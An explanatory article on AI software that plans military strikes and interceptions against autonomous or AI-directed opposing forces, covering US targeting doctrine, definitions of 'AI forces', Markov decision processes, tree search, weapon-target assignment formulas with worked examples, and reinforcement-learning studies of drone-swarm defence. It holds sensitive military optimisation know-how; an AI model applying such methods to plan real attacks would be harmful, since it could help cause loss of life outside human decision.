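# AI Strike Planning Against Adversary AI Forces

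## What a strike planner does and what counts as an AI force

In AI strike planning, software proposes what a military force should attack, with which aircraft, missiles or other means, in what order and when. It produces these proposals by searching a simulated battle for good moves, by learning from many simulated battles, or both. A commander then decides whether to act on them. The opposing force may include drones and robotic vehicles that act without a human at the controls, or it may take its orders from AI software. There is little public evidence on strike planning against such forces. Nearly all of it comes from simulations, wargames and software that faced human or scripted opponents, so claims about how the planning would work against AI forces are usually inferences.

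On 16 September 2026 General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told an air force conference that American formations must assume they will be "hunted by autonomous systems, jammed across the spectrum, and tracked in real time". According to *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (Harper, 2026), he had in mind the war in Ukraine, where some small drones use computer vision to keep flying at a target after losing their radio link or satellite navigation. In the reported remarks, Caine described a danger to US troops and did not mention software for planning strikes against such machines.

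### One strike decision, from aim to assessment

Suppose a commander has to keep a harbour open to supply ships for a week while an opponent sends drones at it. US doctrine, the armed forces' official guidance, divides the job into six phases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) issued the latest public edition. The Pentagon revised it in September 2024 and April 2026, but neither text is public, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, so details may have changed.

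Planning starts with the end state and the commander's objectives, as a targeting course guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff calls them. Here the objective is for ships to unload every day for a week. Next come target development and prioritisation, in which intelligence staff study what the drone attacks depend on (launch sites, a control station, a fuel store) and rank these as targets. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on integrating fires (attacks with weapons at a distance) describes the commander giving guidance to the staff, who develop targets and pass them up.

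Capabilities analysis, the third phase, matches means to targets. A missile fired at one target is no longer available if a better target appears. Andy Markoff, a former Marine who now runs the planning-software company Smack Technologies, faced this problem in Mosul in 2016, with thousands of potential targets and few weapons. He recalled in Military Times' *Defense startup’s AI aims to make every munition count* (2026) that he made these calculations in his head, including whether to hold a weapon back for a target that might never become active.

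*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra and Kanhai, 2026) distinguishes matching assets to effects from generating a course of action, which is a candidate plan stating which units do what, where, when and why. A strike option is a course of action that assigns means of attack to targets and goes to a commander for decision. In the harbour case, the staff might offer one option that attacks every known launch site tonight and uses most of the missiles, and another that attacks only the control station and keeps a reserve. They should also offer the alternative of not striking and putting everything into defending the harbour.

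Staff compare the candidates by playing each one against the enemy's most likely course of action. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes comparing the results by probability of success, estimated damage and reliability. It also warns that an error in predicting the enemy's plan carries over into one's own plan. The harbour options depend heavily on that prediction, since holding missiles in reserve is of little use if the opponent has already sent everything it has.

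In phase four, the commander decides and assigns forces. Human approval belongs in this phase, with a person accepting, changing or rejecting the proposed strike before anyone carries it out. In phase five, the chosen units plan their missions in detail and execute them. For targets that appear too late for the full cycle, the doctrine has a shorter sequence called dynamic targeting. The last phase, which an older edition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff renamed "assessment", compares the result with the aim. Staff may be able to count wrecked launch sites within hours, but it takes longer to find out whether the ships can unload all week.

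A planner is software that generates or ranks courses of action. Commanders use it mainly after targets have been listed and before they make a decision, and they can use it again during execution if the plan breaks down. Omega, Smack's main product, covers both stages in the demonstration that Military Times saw. A commander uploads intelligence and planning documents and selects units and boundaries. Omega then pairs assets with targets, sequences strikes over a month or two, and offers options with the pros and cons of each. The commander can adjust the plan later as intelligence, weapon stocks or the weather change.

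### Software that does a neighbouring job

Target-recognition software identifies and locates objects before the planner runs. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, started as this kind of software. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment interview recalled that its first public purpose was to find objects in drone video, when people watched the screens all day and still missed a lot. A planner usually treats this information as correct, so it can compute an efficient strike on a building that a person or software has misidentified.

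An autonomous weapon operates at a later stage than a strike planner. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of such weapons, and that the Pentagon's definitions rest mainly on the operator's role rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Even a very sophisticated planner does not meet this definition, because it proposes attacks but cannot carry them out. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so the wording may change.

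Training wargames are harder to separate from planners, since both simulate battles. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an experimental US Army tool with two modes, only one of which is a planner. In simulation mode, a squad leader rehearses a plan by drawing a route and watching a playback that includes the enemy's simulated response. In the planning mode, the software runs through many possible friendly and enemy actions and recommends a course of action.

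A single product may perform several of these functions. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, the network's national security analyst described AI that builds target packages, assigns strike assets and assesses damage almost instantly. Those tasks cover target development, planning and assessment.

### Four tests of the definition

Adversary AI forces are opposing drones, robotic vehicles or other assets that act autonomously, and forces whose moves AI software chooses. "Act autonomously" can reasonably be taken to mean that a machine chooses among possible moves after launch based on what its sensors detect; flying without a pilot is not enough.

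On that reading, an attack drone that flies to coordinates a person entered before take-off does not qualify because, like an old-fashioned missile, it makes no choices that a planner would have to anticipate. If AI software chose the routes and targets for a salvo of such drones, the force that launched them would qualify under the second half of the definition, but the individual drones still would not.

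A drone that selects its own targets is clearly an AI force. The kind that Caine described, which homes on a target after losing its link, falls between that drone and a preprogrammed one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether the weapon selects the target, so a drone that finishes an attack on a target its operator chose is semi-autonomous in Pentagon terms. It still fits the broader definition of an AI force during the last part of its flight, when it steers by its own sensors. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category also includes weapons that attack a "target group" selected by an operator. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the Pentagon interprets that phrase, and a loose interpretation would leave a good deal of choice to the machine.

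A crewed unit that follows AI recommendations is the hardest case to classify. CNA's *Pentagon pressure to move AI faster drives Smack's new funding round* reports that Smack is developing Alpha, a flexible forearm display that would bring its planning software to troops in the field. If an opposing squad carried a similar display and did whatever appeared on it, software would be choosing the squad's moves, whatever the formal chain of command. A leader who weighed each suggestion and often refused would still be choosing them. The unit counts as an AI force to the degree that the recommendations determine what it does, and an opponent may be unable to tell this from outside. The unit contains people in either case, so "AI force" does not mean a force without human lives in it.

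A data centre that runs military software alongside civilian services is not an AI force, because it doesn't manoeuvre or select targets itself, although the software it runs may do so for units elsewhere. It can still be targeted. An investor quoted in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) cited Iran's targeting of an Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain as proof that such sites are vulnerable. Calling a mixed-use site part of an "AI force" would not settle whether an attack on it can be lawful.

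### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

Planning software models a battle as a series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. In a simple defensive example with invented numbers, a depot has two interceptors left and must hold out for two hours. One drone is approaching now, and a second will come in the next hour with probability p. An interceptor stops a drone four times out of five. The crew can fire one interceptor at the first drone or both together, and there is no time for a second attempt.

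The *state* is everything the choice depends on: interceptors left, hours left, and whether a drone is approaching. The *action* is to fire one or both. The *transition* gives the probability of each possible next state, based on the interceptors' chance of missing and the chance p of another drone. The *reward* is a number that represents what the depot's commander wants, here minus 10 for every drone that gets through. A *policy* is a rule that maps each observed state to an action, such as "fire one now and keep the other for the last hour".

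If the crew fires both, the first drone gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for an expected loss of 0.4 points. The depot then has nothing left for a second drone, which adds an expected loss of 10p. Firing one loses an average of 2 points in the first hour and 2p in the second. When p is 0.5, firing one loses 3 points on average and firing both loses 5.4. When p is 0.1, firing one loses 2.2 and firing both loses 1.4. The two policies tie at p = 0.2. The best policy therefore depends on p, which the opponent controls. If the opponent can see the depot run out of interceptors, p will probably change.

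Corbett gives the general form, called a Markov decision process. The software looks for the policy with the highest expected return, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The depot sums leave out discounting, which makes little difference over two hours. In AGAMOTTO, a state could be a set of friendly and enemy positions, and an action could be a single step or a shot. The reward for an attack mission adds five points for eliminating the enemy squad and subtracts five for losing one's own, with smaller amounts for individual soldiers, movement towards or away from the enemy, and collisions with obstacles, but no entry for civilians.

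Model-based planning uses the transition directly. The planner has a forward model, a simulator or learned predictor that estimates what follows from an action in a given situation, and it tries out sequences of moves there before recommending one, much as the depot sums did by hand. Model-free reinforcement learning does not look ahead in this way. A learner repeatedly tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy, then applies that policy when a decision is needed. Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022), in a review led by the US Army Research Laboratory, stress that the distinction depends on whether the learner uses transition probabilities to choose its actions, not on whether it contains a neural network. Despite the name, model-free learners in military research usually practise inside a simulator too, as AGAMOTTO's do. Look-ahead can take account of a new situation but needs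 computing time while the commander waits. A learned policy can be applied at once, but Corbett notes that training can take days or weeks, and Asher and colleagues find that current algorithms do not generalise beyond the situations they met in training. Many systems therefore combine the two, using a learned policy to suggest promising moves and a forward model to test them.

Language models are useful here partly because military orders are text. Park and colleagues propose using one to extract the assigned tasks and the purpose of an operation from a written order. Reinforcement learning needs someone to define states, actions and rewards in advance. *IFPV* (2026) gives another reason to look beyond it, which is that automated methods often fail to produce plans that several platforms can carry out together with the resources they have. Its framework pairs plan generation with a separate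 verification step. Markoff told Defense One that general models such as Claude cannot do the detailed calculations of time and space that a strike sequence requires. He sells the alternative, so his view needs independent testing, but it explains why a vendor might use a language model to read the order and a different system to schedule the strikes.

### What is public

Of the systems described publicly, Smack Technologies' Omega comes closest to a working strike planner built on reinforcement learning. CNA reported in August 2026 that Smack had won two prototyping contracts in July and that the company says Omega generates options in minutes and repairs broken plans in seconds. In September, Markoff told Military Times that the company was moving from prototype to production and had contracts with three branches of the US armed forces. Vincent (2026) reported in *Smack Technologies lands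 new deal for AI prototype* that a further deal in October was again for a prototype. *Smack Raises $61 Million Series B to Bring Intelligent Autonomy* (Smack Technologies, 2026) describes an adversary that "adapts in real time", which would fit a competent human staff as well as a machine. None of these accounts presents AI forces as Omega's particular target.

Other US programmes are more general. *Indo-Pacific Command Gets AI Tools for Wargaming and Operational Planning* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes Thunderforge, which uses AI agents and language models to help theatre commands with planning and wargaming. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) covers a tool for generating target options, and the Pentagon has announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that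 the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The unpublished April 2026 doctrine, however, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

The academic work is at an earlier stage. AGAMOTTO is still under development, and its first scenario has two squads of about ten soldiers each in a mock village, without vehicles, artillery or aircraft. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) calls COA-GPT, another generator of courses of action, experimental. Vidra and Kanhai built a small offline benchmark with synthetic scores, and while building it they had to fix a fault that kept the scenario description from affecting the plans.

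As of autumn 2026, the open literature describes experimental planners and general systems for generating options, but no fielded reinforcement-learning planner built specifically to strike AI forces. A classified one could exist. Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, write that secrecy makes it hard to assess how mature such systems are.

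## Planning by searching a model of the battle

A planner that looks ahead in a forward model starts by proposing possible actions. For the harbour, these might be moving interceptors closer to the docks, attacking the control station, or waiting an hour. The forward model predicts the situation that would follow each action, and a scoring rule gives each predicted situation a number. The planner drops the actions that score poorly, adds a second action to the better ones, and repeats this until time runs out. It then recommends the first action of the best sequence. If the commander approves and a unit carries it out, sensors report what happened, and the planner starts again from the observed situation, which may differ from the predicted one.

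The forward model also needs a way to choose the opponent's moves. This can be a fixed script or, as in *IFPV*, a separate opponent model.

The cycle can fail even when the software works as designed. The planner may never examine the good sequences because there are too many possible ones, or its forward model may predict the wrong results for them.

### Why a planner cannot try everything

Even AGAMOTTO's two squads of about ten soldiers each can move in too many ways to check one by one, and a computer a billion times faster would not change that. If each soldier can step in one of four directions or stay put, a squad of ten has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combined moves in a single step. Over ten steps it has about 8 × 10⁶⁹ possible sequences, and counting the other squad's moves squares that number.

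Hidden information makes planning even harder. If an opponent has hidden four drone launchers among 20 possible sites, there are 4,845 possible arrangements, and a plan that works against one may fail against another. The commander has to choose a plan without knowing which arrangement is real, so finding the best plan for each one isn't enough.

Long horizons add steps and delay the evidence about whether a choice was good. In the harbour case, a search that stops after two days will assign almost no value to saving a missile needed on the sixth night.

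### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search deals with these numbers by sampling. It builds a tree that starts from the current situation. Each branch is an action that leads to the situation the forward model predicts. In each of many rounds, the search follows branches that have scored well so far, but sometimes tries ones it has rarely visited. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds one new situation and estimates how the battle would end from there. The basic version does this by playing random moves until the battle ends. The search then uses the result to update the average score of every branch it followed.

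After thousands of rounds, most of the visits have gone to a few promising lines of play, and the planner recommends the opening action with the most visits or the best average score. On the opponent's turns, the search favours branches that are good for the opponent, so a plan doesn't score well merely because the opponent plays badly. The search accounts for chance by sampling outcomes, so an interceptor that works 70% of the time works in about 70% of the rounds that use it.

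Random play is a poor guide to how a battle would end, since units that move at random rarely do anything dangerous. Many planners therefore use a value function, which estimates directly how good a situation is. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write code for a forward model and several value functions, based on a game's rules and some recorded play. The researchers had no correct values to check these functions against, so they held a tournament and kept the winner. Tree search with these programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games.

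Half of the games had hidden information. For these, the language model wrote another program that guessed hidden situations consistent with what the player had seen, and the search used those guesses to plan. The researchers could test whether a guess was possible, but not whether the program produced each possibility as often as it should. A military planner with the same weakness could list every site where a launcher might be and still badly misjudge how likely each site was.

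Lehrach and colleagues write that if all the generated parts are correct, more computing time brings play closer to optimal. Games can meet this condition because a program can copy their written rules, and tests can check the program against recorded moves. A battle has no such rules, and if the model is wrong, more computing time only finds the best plan for a battle that differs from the real one.

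### Assigning weapons to targets

The static weapon-target assignment problem is what remains after removing time, hidden information and the opponent's replies. All the weapons and targets are known, and all the weapons act at once. Alan Manne formulated it in 1958, and Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the standard version. Target j has a value Vⱼ. There are Wᵢ weapons of type i, and one of them destroys target j with probability pᵢⱼ. The planner chooses xᵢⱼ, the number of type-i weapons to send against target j, so as to minimise

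Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

without assigning more weapons of any type than it has. The product is the probability that every weapon assigned to target j fails, assuming that they fail independently. In attack, Vⱼ represents how much the planner's side wants the target destroyed. In defence, it can represent the value of whatever an incoming drone threatens.

Suppose a defender has two interceptors, each 70% effective, and two drones are approaching. One threatens an asset worth 10 and the other an asset worth 6. A drone that gets through destroys its target. The table gives the expected loss for each plan, both with these values and with the second asset worth only 2.

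| Plan | Assets worth 10 and 6 | Assets worth 10 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One interceptor at each drone | 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 | 3 + 0.6 = 3.6 |
| Both at the first drone | 0.9 + 6 = 6.9 | 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 |
| Both at the second drone | 10 + 0.54 = 10.54 | 10 + 0.18 = 10.18 |

Splitting the interceptors is best with the original values, but concentrating them on the first drone is best when the second asset is worth 2. The drones, interceptors and probabilities are unchanged, so a value that a person set has reversed the plan. The plans tie when the second asset is worth 3, because a second interceptor then saves 2.1 points on average whether it is aimed at the first drone (10 × 0.3 × 0.7) or the second (3 × 0.7).

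The best plan also depends on the formula the planner maximises. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) also considers a planner that maximises the chance of hitting every target. In the example, splitting the interceptors stops both drones with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while concentrating them can never stop both. This planner would split the interceptors even if the second asset were worth almost nothing.

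Norkin also adds hard limits on the chance that a particular target survives. If the first drone must have no more than a 10% chance of getting through, both interceptors must be assigned to it, even though this raises the expected loss to 6.9 under the original values. If the same limit applies to both drones, two interceptors are not enough. The software can report this, but a person has to decide whether to relax the limit or find more interceptors.

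### Exact and approximate answers

With two interceptors, a person can list every plan, but with 80 different weapons and 80 targets there are 80⁸⁰ ways to use every weapon. Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that no known method always finds the best answer in a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

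NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many particular cases are easy. If all the weapons are identical, a greedy rule that assigns each weapon in turn to the target where it most reduces the expected loss gives the best plan. In the two-drone example, the first interceptor would save 7 points against the first drone or 4.2 against the second, so it goes to the first. The next would save another 2.1 against the first drone or 4.2 against the second, so it goes to the second.

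The greedy rule can fail when weapons differ. For example, two drones might each threaten a different asset worth 10 points. Interceptor A stops the first drone 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time. Interceptor B stops the first 80% of the time and cannot reach the second. The greedy rule sends A to the first drone, where it saves an expected 9 points, so B can only be sent to the first drone too. The expected loss is 10.2 points. Sending B to the first drone and A to the second reduces the expected loss to 4.

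An exact method finds the best plan and proves that no other plan is better. Branch and bound, a common exact method, divides the plans into groups and calculates a limit on how good any plan in each group could be. It discards a group if that limit is worse than the best plan found so far. A heuristic looks for a good plan but doesn't prove that it is the best. The heuristic that Ahuja and colleagues designed starts from a reasonable assignment and then swaps weapons among several targets at a time for as long as this improves the plan.

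Ahuja and colleagues compared exact methods with a heuristic on randomly generated problems, because the real data are classified. With 80 weapons and 80 targets, their best exact method took 58,477 seconds (about 16 hours). The heuristic took 0.156 seconds and came within 0.0003% of the best score.

Exact methods have improved a great deal since then. One approach takes logarithms, which turn the product of failure probabilities into a sum. The expected loss for each target then follows a smooth curve, which Norkin approximates with short straight lines, as closely as the user wants, so that standard optimisation software can solve the problem. *Weapon-target assignment problem: Exact and approximate solution algorithms* had already reported a method that handled up to 1,500 weapons and 1,000 targets, with plans within 2% of the best possible after two hours. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025),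 in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*, report exact solutions in seconds to problems that used to take hours, and say that their method scales to 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop.

Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, still call exact methods impractical for large real-world problems. Bertsimas and Paskov's results make that hard to accept as a general claim about the static problem. A better reason for using an approximation in Mammadov and colleagues' setting is that no single computer has all the information, since each platform knows only its own weapons and the targets it can see. The platforms propose assignments according to how much each would reduce the expected loss, and exchange messages to settle conflicts.

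In practice, errors in the inputs probably matter more than the last fraction of a per cent in the score. In the two-drone example, with assets worth 10 and 6, the best plan changes from splitting to concentrating if the interceptors are actually less than 40% effective. An exact method that assumes they are 70% effective would still recommend splitting, and its proof that this is optimal would hold only under that assumption.

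### Replanning after each result

In the static problem, the planner commits every weapon at once. In the dynamic version, the planner uses some weapons, observes the result and decides what to do next. Mammadov and colleagues call one form of this "shoot-look-shoot".

The two-drone example shows the value of seeing the result of one shot before firing the next. Suppose the defender has time to fire one interceptor at the drone threatening the asset worth 10, see what happens, and then fire the other. If the first interceptor succeeds, the second goes to the other drone, and the expected loss is 1.8. If it fails, the second goes to the same drone again, and the expected loss is 3 + 6 = 9. The overall expected loss is 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.96, compared with 4.8 for the best plan that fires both at once. This improvement comes entirely from the observation, so it disappears if the drones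 arrive too quickly or the defender cannot tell whether the first interceptor worked.

Replanning too often can make interceptors switch back and forth between targets. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) warn of this in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, which studies interceptors that get new assignments at fixed intervals and follow ordinary guidance rules in between. Conventional planners of this kind score each pairing of interceptor and target with a weighted sum of factors such as distance, speed and the target's priority. Autenrieb and Ostermann consider the weights brittle. They instead have a language model make the assignments without preset weights, and report more consistent assignments in simulation. They describe this approach as interpretable, but a commander who wanted to know how much a power station had counted against a fuel store would have no weight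 to look up.

### Forward models learned from data

Engineers can write a forward model by hand, as they do for most military simulators, or a planner can learn one from records of what happened after past actions. The best-known early success with a learned model was MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020. Earlier game-playing programs had used tree search with the rules built in. MuZero learned a model that predicted what mattered to its choices, and ran Monte Carlo tree search on that model in Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. The model was latent, which means it represented situations as internal numbers and did not have to produce a picture of the board that a person could check.

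*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents StarWM, a learned model whose predictions people can read. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. The team recorded 100 games between a scripted player and the game's built-in computer opponent, and turned them into about 50,000 training examples. Each example contains a text description of what the player could see, the actions the player took over the next five seconds, and what the player could see afterwards. StarWM is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained to predict the last part from the other two.

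In the planner built around StarWM, a second language model proposes actions, StarWM predicts the view five seconds later, and the second model keeps or revises its proposal. The planner does not search a tree. In one case, the second model proposed a supply building, but the prediction showed that this would leave it short of minerals, so it trained a worker instead.

With a 32-billion-parameter model choosing the actions, adding StarWM raised the win rate against the built-in opponent from 20% to 50% at the "Hard" level, from 25% to 40% at "Harder", and from 20% to 50% at "VeryHard". These figures come from only 20 matches per setting. Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test at "VeryHard" with an 8-billion-parameter model, which won 5 of 100 matches alone and 23 of 100 with StarWM, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

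Some of the improvement came from reconsidering proposals rather than from the forecasts. When the smaller model reviewed its own proposals without forecasts, it wasted much less time waiting for supplies, although it won only one of 20 matches. It won two with an untrained language model as the simulator and four with StarWM. These differences are too small to show how much the trained forecasts added to the win rate.

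Zhang and colleagues also paused the game while the software worked. With the smaller model, each decision took 11.6 seconds on average, compared with 2 seconds without StarWM. The planner looked five seconds ahead, so in an unpaused game the predicted moment would have passed before it acted.

### How errors grow over a long plan

Zhang and colleagues compared StarWM with a simple forecast that copies the present view unchanged. They also trained a separate version of StarWM to predict ten seconds ahead. The table shows some of the errors. Position errors measure how far the predicted layout of units and buildings is from the real one, with a penalty for missing or invented units.

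| Forecast error | Copy, 5 s | StarWM, 5 s | Copy, 10 s | StarWM, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own minerals | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Own positions | 8.37 | 3.46 | 12.90 | 5.48 |
| Enemy unit health (percentage points) | 9.15 | 7.90 | 12.46 | 12.60 |
| Enemy positions | 16.13 | 18.09 | 21.63 | 23.12 |

StarWM predicts the player's own side well, and its errors grow moderately when the prediction horizon doubles. Its forecasts of enemy positions are worse than assuming the enemy will stand still. Adding two earlier views to its input reduced the five-second error only slightly, to 17.87. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to hidden information, since a single view doesn't determine what unseen units will do.

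This result is directly relevant to planning against AI forces because the opponent was software. Although the built-in opponent varied its style of play, the case was fairly easy because StarWM had trained on games against the same program. Forecasts of an unfamiliar military AI would probably be worse, but the experiment did not test this.

The ten-second figures come from a model that predicted ten seconds ahead in a single step. A planner that looks further ahead usually chains short forecasts, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. If each forecast gets the important facts right 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, the whole chain is right 60% of the time after 10 steps, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50.

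Errors accumulate at different rates. Suppose each step adds one unit of new error and multiplies the error it inherits by a factor L. After ten steps the total is about 4.5 units if L is 0.8, 10 units if L is 1, and 26 units if L is 1.2. Errors shrink when a truck is driving to a known depot, because a wrong guess about its speed stops mattering once it arrives. In combat, they often grow. Whether one drone gets through may determine whether a radar survives, which may determine what the defenders can see for the rest of the night.

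A planner that searches many chained forecasts also tends to select plans that look good because of the model's errors. To limit this, the planner can look only a short distance ahead, estimate the rest with a value function, carry out one action and replan. Each new observation replaces a prediction, so errors do not build up over the whole week. But the value function can still be wrong about the distant future, and replanning cannot recover a missile that the harbour's defenders have already fired.

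## Learning to plan from simulated battles

A reinforcement learning planner does most of its computing before anyone needs a decision. It plays through a simulated engagement many thousands of times and adjusts its policy so that actions followed by good results become more likely.

The aim is still the highest discounted return. Written from any step t onwards, this is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

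The second form is the useful one for learning because it expresses the return from now on as the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step. A learner can therefore improve its estimate for one situation by using its estimate for the next.

Q-learning, a common method, does this directly. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-rated actions afterwards. After each step it applies the rule

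new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose the learner in the depot example has two interceptors, no discounting and an α of 0.1. Its estimate is −3 for firing one interceptor at the first drone, and −1 for the next hour with one interceptor left. If the shot misses, the depot loses 10 points, and the first estimate moves a tenth of the way from −3 to −11, which makes it −3.8. If the shot hits, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to −1 instead, which makes it −2.8. Hits are four times as common as misses, so these changes cancel out on average and the estimate stays near −3. The earlier calculations also gave −3 when the chance of a second drone was 0.5. The learner reaches this estimate by trial and error, without being given that chance or the interceptor's reliability.

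The depot has few enough states for a table of estimates. A battle has far too many, so most current systems use a neural network to produce the estimates. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (Black and Darken, 2024) explains that a network can apply what it has learned to new states, but may also fit its training battles too closely and act irrationally in new ones.

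### Exploration, credit and generalisation

A learner that always took the highest-rated action could get stuck. If its first few single shots at the depot missed, it would switch to firing both interceptors and never find out that single shots do better. Learners therefore explore by taking some actions at random. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025) started training with entirely random choices and steadily reduced the random share to 1% by the end. Random exploration gets harder as battles grow, because a dozen units moving at random rarely achieve anything worth learning from.

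Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a result. If the depot fires both interceptors in the first hour and a drone gets through in the second, the loss arrives an hour after the choice that made it likely. Q-learning connects the two by updating its value estimates one step at a time. The loss first lowers the estimate for having no interceptors, and over later engagements this lowers the estimate for firing both. The discount factor, γ, limits how strongly a result affects the estimates for much earlier actions. With γ at 0.93, a reward loses half its weight after about 10 steps, and with γ at 0.998, after about 350.

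Generalisation means performing well in situations that did not come up in training. A learner's own estimates are a poor guide to how well it generalises. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) reports a test of learned policies in Atlatl, a simple combat simulator in which two sides take turns on a board of hexagons. The scenario had about a billion possible states, and the policies faced 16 scripted opponents. One side's policy held up against all of them, but the other side's earned less against some opponents than its own estimates predicted.

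### Fifty drones and four defenders

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to a problem much like the weapon-target assignments in the previous section. In the simulation, 50 drones fly at an area with three protected zones of different value. Four effectors (weapons that can stop a drone) defend the area from fixed positions, but they take time to turn and recharge, so they cannot stop every drone. At each step the policy picks one drone for each effector. At the start, there are 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible combinations.

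The policy works from noisy observations. The simulated sensors get the drones' positions slightly wrong and often get wrong how much explosive they carry. The sensors classify a medium-power drone correctly only 40% of the time.

The reward is zero until a drone hits a zone, when it becomes minus the drone's explosive power multiplied by the zone's value. Palmas divides this by the damage the whole swarm would do if every drone got through, so the total for an engagement lies between −1 and 0. The training therefore penalizes only damage to the zones, not the number of shots fired.

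Palmas trained the policy for 80 million steps with proximal policy optimisation. This method raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, lowers it for those that turned out worse, and limits how much one update can change the policy. With action masking, which removed crashed or destroyed drones from the list of options, training levelled off in about a tenth as many steps.

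The comparison was a hand-written rule that ranks drones by their explosive power, their distance from the zones, and the zones' size and value. Both ran through 500 simulated attacks, with these average results:

| Measure | Hand-written rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the zones | 52.14% | 40.70% |
| Time effectors were locked on a target | 53.29% | 66.81% |
| Use of available weapons | 54.99% | 63.29% |

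The learned policy allowed 22% less damage than the rule did, a reduction of 11.4 percentage points, but about two fifths of the possible damage still happened. Palmas found that both efficiency measures correlated only weakly with damage, so they matter less than they may seem to.

Some of the gain may come from the choice of rule. As printed, its formula scores each drone without considering where an effector is pointing or which drones are assigned to other effectors. Turning time is one of the main limits in this simulation, so a rule that ignored it would waste a lot of effort. Palmas lists a greedy rule that minimises expected loss among the common methods, but the results include neither that rule nor any of the weapon-target assignment methods that Ahuja and colleagues and others developed. The study shows that learning beat one reasonable rule, but it does not show that learning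 beats the best conventional planner.

Palmas describes the attacking drones' behaviour as "pre-computed and non-adaptive". Each drone follows a path fixed before the attack begins, through random waypoints to a random destination, and does not react when the defenders shoot down its neighbours or leave a zone exposed. By the definition used here, these drones are closer to missiles than to an AI force, and the experiment does not measure how the policy would perform against attackers that respond to it.

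Palmas also says that the policy adapts to different attack densities and layouts without retraining. The drones' speeds, sizes, loads and paths varied between engagements, but the zones, effectors and number of drones stayed the same. The results therefore support the claim for new paths and mixtures of drones, but not for new layouts or larger swarms, which weren't tested.

### Slow training and fast decisions

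Each step in Palmas's simulation represents a tenth of a second, so 80 million steps amount to about 93 days of simulated attack. Palmas ran 32 copies of the simulation in parallel, which shortened the training time. Palmas also tried various training settings first, which took computation beyond that of the final run.

Once trained, the policy takes little computation to run. Its network has two layers of 64 units, so each decision probably takes tens of thousands of multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a millisecond. Palmas does not report the actual time, but it is probably far shorter than the several seconds that Zhang and colleagues' StarCraft planner needed.

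A learned policy decides faster than planners that search, but the hand-written rule is also quick and needs no training, so learning has to produce better results to justify its use over such a rule. Decision speed also doesn't account for the time needed to get a new policy when the old one no longer fits.

### Commanders, managers and operators

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a large problem among several levels. A higher level chooses a goal that lasts for many steps, and a lower level works out the moves. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a doctoral dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, designed such a system for Atlatl with three levels:

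- A commander chooses an operating area covering a quarter of the board.
- A manager under that commander chooses a smaller objective area inside it.
- An operator, which is a single unit on the board, moves, attacks or waits.

Each commander starts with three managers, and each manager with three operators. If each of the nine operators has seven options, there are 7⁹, or about 40 million, possible combinations of moves in a turn, while the commander picks from only nine areas.

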